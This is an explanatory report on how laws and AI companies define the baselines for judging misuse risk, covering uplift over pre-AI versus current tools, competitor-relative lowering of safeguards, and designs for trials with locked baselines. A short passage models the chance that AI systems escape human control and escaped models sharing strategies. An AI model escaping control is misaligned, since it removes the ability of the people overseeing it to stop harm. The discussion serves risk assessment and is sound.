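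The law's definition of catastrophic risk contains a baseline. It excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get substantially similar information "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. This baseline is AI-free but has no fixed date, so a developer can invoke the exclusion by pointing to a web page or textbook published yesterday, but not by pointing to another company's chatbot.

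Two kinds of material are hard to classify under this wording. An AI Overview comes from a foundation model, although the pages it cites may not. A blog post written with a chatbot is on an ordinary website, and the exclusion doesn't make clear whether the source is the website or the model. The exclusion also covers only information. A model that diagnoses a novice's failed experiment may be giving help that has no close equivalent on any public page.

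New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version concerned deaths, injuries or damage that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled", and had no comparable exclusion for public information. Deciding whether a model materially enabled something requires judging what would have happened without it, but the bill set no date for that comparison and did not mention other models. The governor signed it that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

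The EU AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This baseline rises as the best models improve. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, and that number is fixed unless the European Commission changes it. A model can therefore remain covered after better ones appear.

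The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its description of CBRN risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, but does not specify when or with what tools evaluators should measure those barriers. Companies that sign the code define their own risk tiers, so they also choose their own baselines.

The code is stricter about comparing one model with another. A developer can do less testing if its new model is similarly safe to a "safe reference model", which must normally have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible error. This prevents a developer from repeatedly avoiding full testing through a long series of small improvements.

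| Law or code | What the wording covers | Comparator | Dated? | Do other AI models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Exclusion for public information | Public sources other than foundation models | No | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Harm a model materially enabled | None | No | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities | The most advanced general-purpose models | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN risk | Barriers facing malicious actors | No | Not stated |

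### One model under three wordings

Suppose evaluators test a hypothetical model, Larch, by having novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for making a known biological agent. With Larch, 30% succeed. Suppose the evaluators also know that 6% would have succeeded with the tools of 2021, and that 26% succeed with today's search engines and the best open-weight model.

None of the three companies' thresholds below gives a number for how much help is too much. Suppose the reviewers agree that "meaningful" or "significant" uplift means at least 15 percentage points.

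| Wording | Uplift from Larch | Has Larch crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: compared with the tools of 2021 | 24 points | Yes |
| Microsoft: compared with current tools, including open-weight models | 4 points | No, on uplift alone |
| Anthropic: "significantly help", with no comparator | 24 or 4 points | Depends on the comparator the reviewer chooses |

Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify a baseline, but the reviewers could use the 2023 tools that the company uses as a baseline elsewhere. Larch would then cross the threshold if no more than 15% of novices would have succeeded with those tools, but nobody knows that success rate either.

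Suppose another company releases an open-weight model as good as Larch a month later. Under Microsoft's wording, Larch's uplift falls from 4 points to zero, even though Larch has not changed and novices who use it still succeed 30% of the time. Under OpenAI's wording, its uplift stays at 24 points. Whether a safety decision should follow the first result or the second depends on what thresholds are for, which is a separate question.

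### Nobody can now supply the tools of 2021

The example assumed that evaluators knew the 6% figure, but a team applying OpenAI's wording in 2026 cannot recreate 2021 conditions for a control group. Evaluators can try to rebuild some old tools from archives and block chatbots and AI answers, but novices can still read AI-written web pages and use what they have already learned from AI.

The wording also leaves open what the 2021 toolkit contains. "Unlimited access" might include paid scientific journals and specialist software that most novices would never have bought. Some AI tools were also available in 2021. Programmers could use GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither would have given a novice much practical help, but a team that defined its control condition strictly by date would have to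 include both.

The uplift measured against a modern control group is still a lower bound on the uplift since 2021 if people with today's non-AI tools do at least as well as people with 2021 tools would have done. Suppose 14% of the modern group succeed, compared with 30% of people with Larch. The uplift since 2021 is then at least 16 points, which is above the reviewers' limit of 15. But if 20% of the modern group succeed, evaluators know only that the uplift is at least 10 points, so they can't tell whether Larch has crossed the threshold. The bound fails if people have become worse at working without AI, or if the web has become less useful.

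The thresholds for AI research are easier to apply in one respect, because developers have records of past models' scores and can estimate how fast AI improved in a given year. But Anthropic's policy calls for an estimate of how fast AI would be improving now without AI's help, which developers can only guess because no company is running a second research programme without AI.

As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a new threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Applying that practice to Larch with the 20% control group would mean stronger safeguards.

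## Should danger be judged against the world before AI or the world as it is?

Larch, the hypothetical model from the threshold example, lets 30% of novices complete a laboratory task that 6% could have completed with the tools of 2021. Once another company releases an equally good open-weight model, Larch adds nothing to what novices can already do. Its developer must then decide whether to keep the filters that stop Larch from helping people make weapons. The filters cost money, sometimes refuse legitimate biologists, and now prevent very little when judged against the world as it is. But novices are five times as likely to succeed as they were before AI, which is a reason to keep the filters.

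### The case for the world as it is

A safeguard reduces risk only if it changes what attackers manage to do. If everyone Larch refuses can get the same help elsewhere within minutes, its filters inconvenience biologists and protect nobody. Similarly, a law that delays one model's release does no good if an equally capable model is free to download.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the original case for this kind of comparison. Other researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was on the public internet, so the demonstrations did not establish that open models had made an attack more likely. They proposed assessing marginal risk in six steps:

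1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences society already has, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, so those six could not on their own establish an increase in risk. When they applied the steps themselves, the result depended on the type of misuse. They judged that open models added little to the danger of attackers finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's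 consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a specific person. The judgement about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024 and would have to be redone for today's.

Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as with the status quo, so their six steps don't commit anyone to a post-AI baseline. They also warn that their method cannot settle release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

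Comparing an AI system directly with the process it replaces is also more feasible than measuring how many mistakes each one makes, according to *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators often can't count those mistakes because the true outcomes take too long to emerge or cost too much to check.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to scrutiny before release. It recommends standard tests for open models that only match the best closed ones, and the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring for those that exceed them. It also reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. A developer that says its release adds little may therefore have no good measurement of what it adds.

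AI companies extend the argument to their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), collects their reasons. OpenAI argued that a competitor's unprotected model could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Anthropic, in its policy at the time, called the increase in risk from lowering its own safeguards in such a case "small". Google DeepMind argued that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

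Anthropic's current policy adds an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is harder to check than the claim that attackers will switch models, because it depends on how much good a leading company's safety research does. A company also has an obvious interest in believing it. Williams and colleagues note that a strong safety record can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for regulation, so acting alone may put a company at less of a disadvantage than the argument implies.

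### The case for the world before AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, argue that a post-AI baseline can make every model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 3%, and an agreed rule allows each release to add at most 0.2 percentage points. Ten releases that each add the maximum would raise the chance to 5% without breaking the rule. A developer whose model would add 0.4 points could comply by releasing it in two stages.

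Alaga and Chen give the technology of 2023 as a possible pre-AI baseline. Their post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so one dangerous release is enough to raise it. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what contributes to risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

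Preparing to reduce the total is the most demanding of these, because a developer must first decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably.

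Waiting for clearer evidence is especially risky with open-weight models. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but opposes deciding whether to release a model openly by comparing it with the previous open release. It calls this a "slippery slope" because total risk could grow exponentially as each release raises the baseline for the next.

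### What a company must know before it relies on a competitor

Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they criticize one use of it, in which a company lowers its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. They found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

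Before using this argument, a company would have to establish that the competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold. That is difficult even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model required them. Judging a competitor's model from publicity is harder, because the tests may differ and the claims may be exaggerated. It could help for companies to test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

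The company would also have to confirm that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, which is hard because outsiders can't see all of them and different methods can give equal protection. Finally, it would have to judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk, although there is no agreement on how large a "meaningful" increase is. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could bias all these judgements towards lowering safeguards, and that companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would make these judgements.

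These checks are easier when the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone can download it, test it for as long as they like and try to remove its safeguards. An argument that relies on an open-weight model therefore deserves more trust than one that relies on a hosted model the company has barely examined.

Even if both models are equally capable, total misuse risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three and assess whether each is likely to hold.

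| Condition | Why it may fail | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the competitor's risky model | Its dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge | Questionable |
| Attackers can easily switch to it | It may need powerful computers or be hard to set up | Questionable |
| Using both models gives attackers no extra help | Each model may be good at different parts of the work | Unlikely |

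If a company's safeguards stop *n* attackers and a share *s* of them switch successfully to the competitor's model, then:

extra attackers helped by removing the safeguards = *n*(1 − *s*)

If 80 of 100 attackers switch to a competitor's model and 20 give up, removing the safeguards helps 20 more attackers. The increase is zero only if everyone switches. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the 80 who switched could now use both models together, so some of them might succeed who would have failed with the competitor's model alone.

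### Accidents and loss of control

Whether people can switch to another chatbot matters when they are looking for dangerous help. But most people who get bad medical advice from a chatbot were not looking for a dangerous one, so the existence of a worse chatbot elsewhere does not protect them. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accident risks to grow with the number of people exposed.

Suppose two companies each have a chatbot with 50 million users. With good safeguards, a chatbot seriously harms one user per million each year, and with poor safeguards it harms five. If one company has good safeguards and the other has poor ones, the yearly total is 50 + 250, or 300 people. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match, the total rises to 500. Its decision harms 200 more people a year, even though its chatbot is then no more dangerous than its competitor's.

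Loss of control could accumulate in a similar way. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. That chance would be lower if both models were likely to fail in the same circumstances. It could be higher if escaped models exchanged code or strategies, a possibility Williams and colleagues raise.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of an attack without language models from historical rates and past cases, then estimates how much the models add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. If the risk before AI was zero, all of the current risk counts as an increase, so a pre-AI baseline gives the same result as measuring the total. A post-AI baseline gives a lower result once anyone else has a risky model.

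*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors using marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as AI systems that go rogue. It also recommends stating the increase in risk as an absolute amount, because a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks.

### The European transport rule

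European transport regulation has long used a comparative standard called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This resembles a post-AI baseline, because the point of comparison changes as technology does.

But GAMAB makes the standard stricter over time, since each safer system raises the requirement for the next one, while a rule that lets a company match a careless competitor can make the standard looser. A new railway system also often replaces an old one, so total risk does not rise if the new system is at least as safe and carries the same traffic, whereas a new AI model usually joins those already in use.

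Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against acceptability criteria fixed in advance, with a stable baseline, while AI developers use many different baselines. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer precedent in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already study the same virus. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

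### Does a pre-AI threshold stay crossed for ever?

Once a model exceeds a threshold measured against a 2021 baseline, every equally helpful successor will exceed it too. Evaluators then can't use the yes-or-no result to tell which of two new models is more dangerous. This is a drawback, but not a good reason to move the baseline. If the threshold is meant to switch on safeguards, they should stay on as long as the danger that justified them remains.

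Evaluators can still compare models by the size of the uplift. Larch adds 24 points over the tools of 2021, and a successor with a 50% success rate would add 44. Developers can also set higher thresholds for more dangerous models, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels.

A more serious problem is that uplift over 2021 can stay high after the danger has fallen. Suppose companies that sell DNA introduce screening that stops nine out of ten attackers who could otherwise complete the laboratory work. Larch's uplift on the laboratory task is still 24 points, but a novice using Larch now has a 3% chance of getting through both stages (30% × 0.1), half the 6% chance in 2021 without the screening. A developer might then reasonably relax some safeguards without changing its baseline. The steps on defences in Kapoor and colleagues' method therefore matter even to people who prefer a pre-AI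 baseline.

### Does the least careful developer set the standard?

Williams and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom", in which one company drops its safeguards and others follow to stay competitive. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the other developer would slow this race but doesn't set a minimum level of protection. That condition alone would allow OpenAI to stop only 45% of dangerous requests if a competitor stopped 40%, or only 15% if another competitor stopped 10%. OpenAI's separate condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is a firmer limit, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

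The race might start without a first defector. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies counted the models they expected competitors to release in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so.

There is some evidence that companies have weakened their promises, but less evidence that they have weakened safeguards already in use. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, though this doesn't show that comparisons with competitors were the cause. Anthropic says in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while competitors with poor safeguards continue, "has not yet arisen".

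Anthropic changed its policy on safeguards in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy committed Anthropic to strong future safeguards but let it lower them if competitors did not match them. The new policy commits it to less, with stronger safeguards promised only if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. The company kept its existing protections but dropped its commitment to pause when it could not keep risks acceptable.

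Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, but came to prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic would do. They argue that keeping the old promise and relying on its escape clause would have given the company an incentive to describe its marginal risk as small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

### Is marginal risk the wrong concept?

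Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. A factory owner who poisons a river can't use another factory upstream as an excuse, and these critics see no reason to treat AI companies differently. In their view, the companies should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and calculating each company's small contribution makes such an agreement less likely.

This objection has some force. Suppose three companies use the same training method, and there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that would make any of their models cause a catastrophe. Withdrawing one model leaves the risk at 10%. Each company can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they have created the entire risk.

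Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single company could have prevented the disease by protecting the worker, but some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that any decision must still be judged by what it changes. A company that knows the total risk is 10% still doesn't know whether filters, a delay or better training would reduce it most. The three-company example mistakenly treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed. If all three stopped together, the risk would fall by 10 percentage points, so an agreement between them would be very valuable even though one company acting alone would achieve nothing. A good estimate of marginal risk would also include the chance that competitors copy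 a company's decision.

That reply is convincing about how to choose between actions, but it doesn't show that a small marginal risk is acceptable. Someone still has to decide how much total risk people should bear.

### Reporting both

Developers can separately report total risk and the change caused by a new release. In the earlier example, a developer would state that the yearly chance of an attack is now 3.2%, that it was 1% before modern AI, and that the newest model accounts for 0.2 percentage points. Readers could then use either baseline without redoing the assessment.

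Anthropic partly does this. Its policy requires regular risk reports to assess, for each kind of threat, the "absolute" risk that remains after safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the August report for covering both absolute and marginal risk. But the ratings are words such as "low", so readers can't add or subtract them.

The absolute ratings have still been useful. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, after finding that its biological-weapons filters had been off on platforms where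 contractors talked to its models. It says the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but admits there may be similar problems it doesn't know about. A company that reported only how its models compared with competitors' might have had no reason to publish either change.

An absolute rating can also be poorly supported. METR found this to be true of Anthropic's February rating for automated research, although later evidence indicated that the model could not do research in key domains.

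"Absolute risk" in these reports also means the risk from Anthropic's own models, not the total risk from all AI systems. If five companies each report a low risk, nobody can calculate the total without a number for each risk and some idea of how much the risks overlap. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring the risk that accumulates across the industry as an open problem. Williams and colleagues think a gradual, unnoticed increase is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

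## What can an evaluator hold fixed, and how?

A developer can report uplift against both an old baseline and a current one only if someone has kept the old one usable. A locked baseline is a comparator fixed by date, contents and procedure, so that evaluators can measure later results against the same thing. Evaluators can no longer lock the tools of 2021, but a team running a study in 2027 can preserve much of what its control group had so that another team can use it in 2030.

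### A list of permitted and blocked tools

"Internet only" is too vague a description of a test condition for anyone to repeat it. In a few days, an evaluator can write a list of permitted and blocked tools that the next team can copy. Hong and colleagues published one for their laboratory trial, with a reason for each entry. A list meant to last for years also needs dates, versions and any settings that change what people see. An entry might be "Google Search, United States, signed out, Web tab, 1–26 February 2027".

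A list of permitted tools fails when a product changes but keeps its name. A word processor or translation site can gain an AI assistant halfway through a study, and a control participant who uses it hasn't broken the rules. Evaluators can catch many of these changes by checking every permitted tool before the study, then running the same twenty searches each morning and saving the result pages.

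*VistaHop* (2026), a test of AI agents that search the web, is a good guide to what to save. The search service it uses offers no fixed version of its ranking system, so the researchers record the provider, query, time, and each result's rank, address, title and snippet. These records let later readers check what the search engine returned, although they can't be used to restore the old search engine.

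An evaluator can also hold the interface fixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same interface as the treatment group, but with the AI features switched off. Otherwise, the control group might do worse just because its software is clumsier.

### Live search without AI answers

Evaluators can keep AI answers out of live search results with an instruction, a browser extension or a firewall. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also suggests keeping the control group away from certain search engines and websites. An instruction takes almost no effort but relies on participants to follow it. Extensions and firewalls need maintenance, because a search company can redesign its results page at any time and the filter may miss the new format.

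Even a perfect filter holds only one feature of the search results page constant. The ranking of the links and the pages they lead to keep changing, so control groups given filtered search in 2027 and 2030 will still be using different versions of the web.

### An archived web with its own search engine

Giving people an archived copy of the web solves that problem. Researchers who test AI agents already use such copies because results from live search are hard to reproduce. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that updates to a live site can make a stored answer wrong, and that anti-bot checks interfere with testing.

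*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 difficult research questions. The researchers started with 1,266 questions and lost about a third, mostly because they couldn't find, download or confirm all the evidence for an answer. Checking the evidence took 14 student annotators more than 400 hours.

They also found that scores depended on the search engine, even when the documents were fixed. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with an engine that matches words and 70.1% with one that matches meaning. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%. People may be less sensitive to the engine than these agents were, but an evaluator should still preserve it along with the pages, including how many results it returns and how much of each page it shows.

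A collection built around known questions won't suit laboratory novices, because nobody can predict everything they will look up. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) provides fixed search over much larger collections. One of these, ClueWeb22, was gathered in 2022 and includes a set of around 200 million pages chosen as likely to be useful. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so ClueWeb22 should contain little chatbot writing. Searching it is one of the few ways left to give a control group something like the web before chatbots.

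Newer snapshots can preserve the web as it is now. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on engineering tasks and lets them search a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, so every model can search the same pages whenever the test takes place. The researchers acknowledge that using this copy doesn't control for what a model already knows or how the search engine ranks pages.

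An archive can also be worse than the web it replaces. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on recordings of online tools such as databases. A request with no match in the recording returns an error, so a new but valid approach counts as a failure. The researchers accept this limitation because live testing would make a model's score depend on the day of the test.

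A control group using an archived web would have the same trouble with dead links. Text collections also lack videos, which novices in the laboratory trial found especially helpful. Any useful material missing from the archive lowers the control group's performance and makes the AI's uplift look larger. For a new snapshot, an evaluator can measure this error by having one small group do the task with the archive and another do it with the live web in the same week.

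### Old models that stay available

An evaluator can compare a new model with an old one only if the old one remains available and unchanged. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that companies guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study, give every version and configuration a clear identifier, and let researchers use stored versions in a secure environment. All three measures depend on the company. An evaluator can ask for a written guarantee before recruiting participants, but has little power to enforce it if the company later retires the model.

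An open-weight model avoids this problem if the evaluator saves the weights along with the software that runs them and the model's instructions, settings and tools. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, lets later teams confirm that the weights haven't changed. Storing a large model is cheap, but running it for hundreds of participants can require a lot of expensive hardware.

The main drawback is that open-weight models can be much weaker than the best hosted ones. In the tests by Cole and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%, while the best result from the Chinese developers that usually release their weights was 13.6%, by Kimi K3.1. An evaluator who wants to use the best model of 2026 as a comparator therefore can't simply substitute the best open-weight model of that year.

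Because newer tools can improve an old model's results, an evaluator can run it once with its original tools and once with current ones.

### Participants' experience with AI

An evaluator can't make the participants of 2030 resemble those of 2027, but can record how they differ. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow. A short practical test is a better measure of AI experience than asking people whether they are "regular users", because regular use in 2030 may involve quite different skills. Researchers should collect this information before assigning participants to arms, so that knowing their arm can't affect their answers.

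Giving all participants the same training narrows the differences between them. The four-hour course in the trial by Hong and colleagues included exercises on images, documents and false answers, and took about 600 participant-hours. People in the LLM arm still varied widely in how much they used the models, from almost no tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to 1.4 million over the study, and 40% never uploaded an image.

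Training can also make participants better at using AI than the novices they are supposed to represent. An evaluator studying ordinary novices might therefore keep the training short and save the materials so that the next study can reuse them.

Stratified assignment prevents chance imbalances between the arms of a trial. Researchers sort people into groups by AI experience and then randomize within each group, so that both arms get similar numbers of experienced users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying by AI experience and subject expertise. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people attended in the morning or afternoon, to make sure there was enough laboratory space.

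Stratification makes the arms within one study more alike, but it doesn't make two studies comparable. If 30% of participants use AI daily in 2027 and 70% do in 2030, a later team can use records of participants' AI use to compare daily users across the two studies. By 2030, though, the few people who don't use AI may be unusual in other ways.

### Work that a later grader can mark again

If evaluators store participants' work, one grader can later mark old and new participants together. A team in 2030 could remove the dates from protocols written by controls in 2027, shuffle them with new ones, and have the same person grade them all. To do this, the team would need the earlier work itself, not just the marks, along with the task instructions, the grading rules and the original verdicts.

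Raw measurements are useful even within a single study. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for their virus-production task to a fifth of its original level after the trial, but before they knew which results belonged to which arm. They could apply the new mark to everyone because staff had recorded a numerical reading for each sample, rather than only a pass or fail against the old mark. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that researchers who change a measure during a study should report the results under both versions.

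Evaluators should also save the evidence that a grader relies on. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, had an AI judge check the same 77 pieces of stored work at submission and again 20 and 30 days later. The scores fell as prices and other details on the web changed. When the judge graded one set of work five times in a row, the scores ranged from 85.5% to 86.3%, so inconsistent judging is unlikely to explain a large drop.

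According to *LongSearchEval* (2026), later researchers can recalculate its published results from 1,600 saved records, but if they run the AI graders again, they may get different answers because the companies that provide the graders have updated them. Some of the cited web pages may also have changed or disappeared. An evaluator who plans to regrade work should therefore save a copy of each important page and use a grader that will still be available, such as an open-weight model or a person with detailed written rules.

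The main difficulties in keeping participants' work for later grading are storage, consent and security. Participants have to agree that strangers may read their work years later, and a study of dangerous tasks may produce records that few people should see. Some work can't be stored at all. A dish of living cells won't last until 2030, so a later grader will have only photographs and readings.

### Getting controls to follow the rules

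Managed laptops and network blocks prevent most AI use during study hours, and logs help researchers spot what gets through. None of these measures covers a participant's own phone at home. Researchers can reduce the temptation to use AI by keeping the study arms apart, shortening the study, or promising the control group access to the AI system afterwards.

Paskov and colleagues note that strong rewards for success make participants behave more like motivated real-world users, but also give the control group a reason to cheat. An hourly wage with no bonus for success removes that reason, but participants may give up too early. An evaluator could instead pay a bonus for attending every session and keeping a complete notebook.

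Experts also suggested an amnesty, in which controls keep their full pay if they admit after the study that they used AI. The exit survey by Hong and colleagues served a similar purpose. Of the 76 controls, four admitted using AI and seven gave no answer. If all seven had used it, contamination would have been 14% instead of 5%. A survey works as an amnesty only if people believe they won't be penalized for honesty, so researchers should pay everyone before asking.

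When people in the control group admit to using AI, researchers still don't know how they would have done without it. Suppose 20 of 100 controls would succeed unaided, and another 10 succeed only because they break the rules and use AI. The measured success rate is 30%. Removing those 10 gives 20 out of 90, or 22%. This is closer to the true 20% but still too high, because all 10 would have failed without AI and should count as failures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends keeping everyone in the main analysis and using a corrected estimate only as a check.

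### What researchers already do and what they have only proposed

Some of the solutions that Paskov and colleagues collected are already in use, while others need cooperation that doesn't yet exist.

| Solution | In use | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Control conventions | Detailed tool lists from individual teams | Standard sets of control tools for common settings, such as academic research |
| Versioned snapshots | Dated model versions, where developers offer them | Guarantees that a hosted model won't change during a study, and secure access to stored versions |
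| Contamination management | Managed devices, blocked websites, activity logs, separate rooms, exit surveys | Formal amnesties, and pay designed to reward compliance |

An evaluator can adopt everything in the contamination row without anyone else's permission. Standard control tools require agreement among research groups, and snapshots require help from AI companies. Many of the detailed recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* come from older fields such as medicine, but nobody had piloted the full set for AI studies when the paper came out.

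### A design with three arms

A two-arm trial has room for only one comparator, either old or current. With a third arm, evaluators can use both. One group gets locked reference tools, another gets today's ordinary tools, and the third gets today's tools plus the new model.

Suppose researchers expect success rates of 10%, 30% and 45% in these three groups. The last column of the table gives the number of people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

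| Comparison | Question it answers | Expected difference | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model and today's tools | What does the new model add now? | 15 points | 160 |
| Today's tools and reference tools | How much have ordinary tools improved? | 20 points | 59 |
| New model and reference tools | How much has changed in total? | 35 points | 22 |

The first two differences add up to the third because all three groups come from the same pool of people and do the same task. Differences measured in separate trials might not add up this way.

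The total includes the gain from today's tools as well as any gain from the new model. Even if the new model were useless, people who had it along with today's tools would succeed about 30% of the time, 20 points above the reference group. If a threshold depends on what the model adds to old tools, the evaluator needs a different third arm, in which people use the new model with the locked reference tools.

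The hardest comparison determines most of the cost. The reference arm can be smaller than the others, but with 22 people its success rate would be very uncertain. Sixty is more reasonable and gives a margin of error of about 11 points on the 35-point total. The next table compares a two-day task with a laboratory trial as long as Hong and colleagues', which had 39 four-hour sessions.

| Design | People | Hours for a two-day task | Hours for a 39-session trial |
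|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms of 160 | 320 | 5,120 | 49,920 |
| The same, plus a reference arm of 60 | 380 | 6,080 | 59,280 |
| Three arms of 160 | 480 | 7,680 | 74,880 |

A small reference arm therefore adds about a fifth to the participant-hours, plus the cost of another room and another set of managed devices. At a stricter significance level of 0.005, each of the two main arms would need about 270 people. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether uplift differs between groups, such as beginners and experienced AI users, requires roughly four times the sample needed for a main effect.

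The current comparison also needs more participants as ordinary tools improve. If today's tools let 40% of people succeed and the new model still raised that to 45%, detecting the difference would take about 1,530 people per arm. Comparing the new model with the reference tools would still take 22 per arm. A developer with a limited budget may be able to measure the total change well but only guess at what its latest model added.

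### What nobody can lock

Participants' knowledge and habits change outside the study. Novices in 2030 may know things a chatbot taught them, and they may also have less practice comparing sources or type long questions into an old search engine that works best with a few keywords. These changes could raise or lower the reference arm's success rate, even if its laptops and archived web are identical to the first study's.

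In a parallel from research on AI agents, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that agents can do well on search tests by guessing an answer from memory and using the search engine mainly to confirm it. On questions about recent, obscure facts, agents without search answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, they scored much lower on these questions than on older ones, and the models ranked in a different order. How useful a fixed search engine is therefore depends on what the searcher already knows.

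Evaluators can measure some of this drift by giving every new group the same short tests of biology knowledge and search skills. They can't undo the drift or recreate the attitude of someone in 2022 who had never used a chatbot and didn't feel deprived without one.

Physical materials are also hard to hold fixed, because an archived page may recommend a laboratory kit that the supplier has since discontinued or changed. Controls who follow the old instructions will fail for a reason unrelated to AI, and the measured uplift will be too large.

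Even a fixed baseline can stop being useful. Suppose that by 2032 a novice can send a typed order to an automated laboratory and receive the finished product by post. A study could still accurately measure how much a chatbot helps people do the work by hand, compared with the tools of 2022, but the result would be a poor measure of the danger if attackers no longer need to do that work by hand. A ceiling effect can also make a baseline useless, for example once 95% of novices succeed with every new model. An evaluator should decide in advance which events would justify retiring a baseline, because a developer that dislikes a result will have a reason to call the baseline outdated.

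### A completed specification

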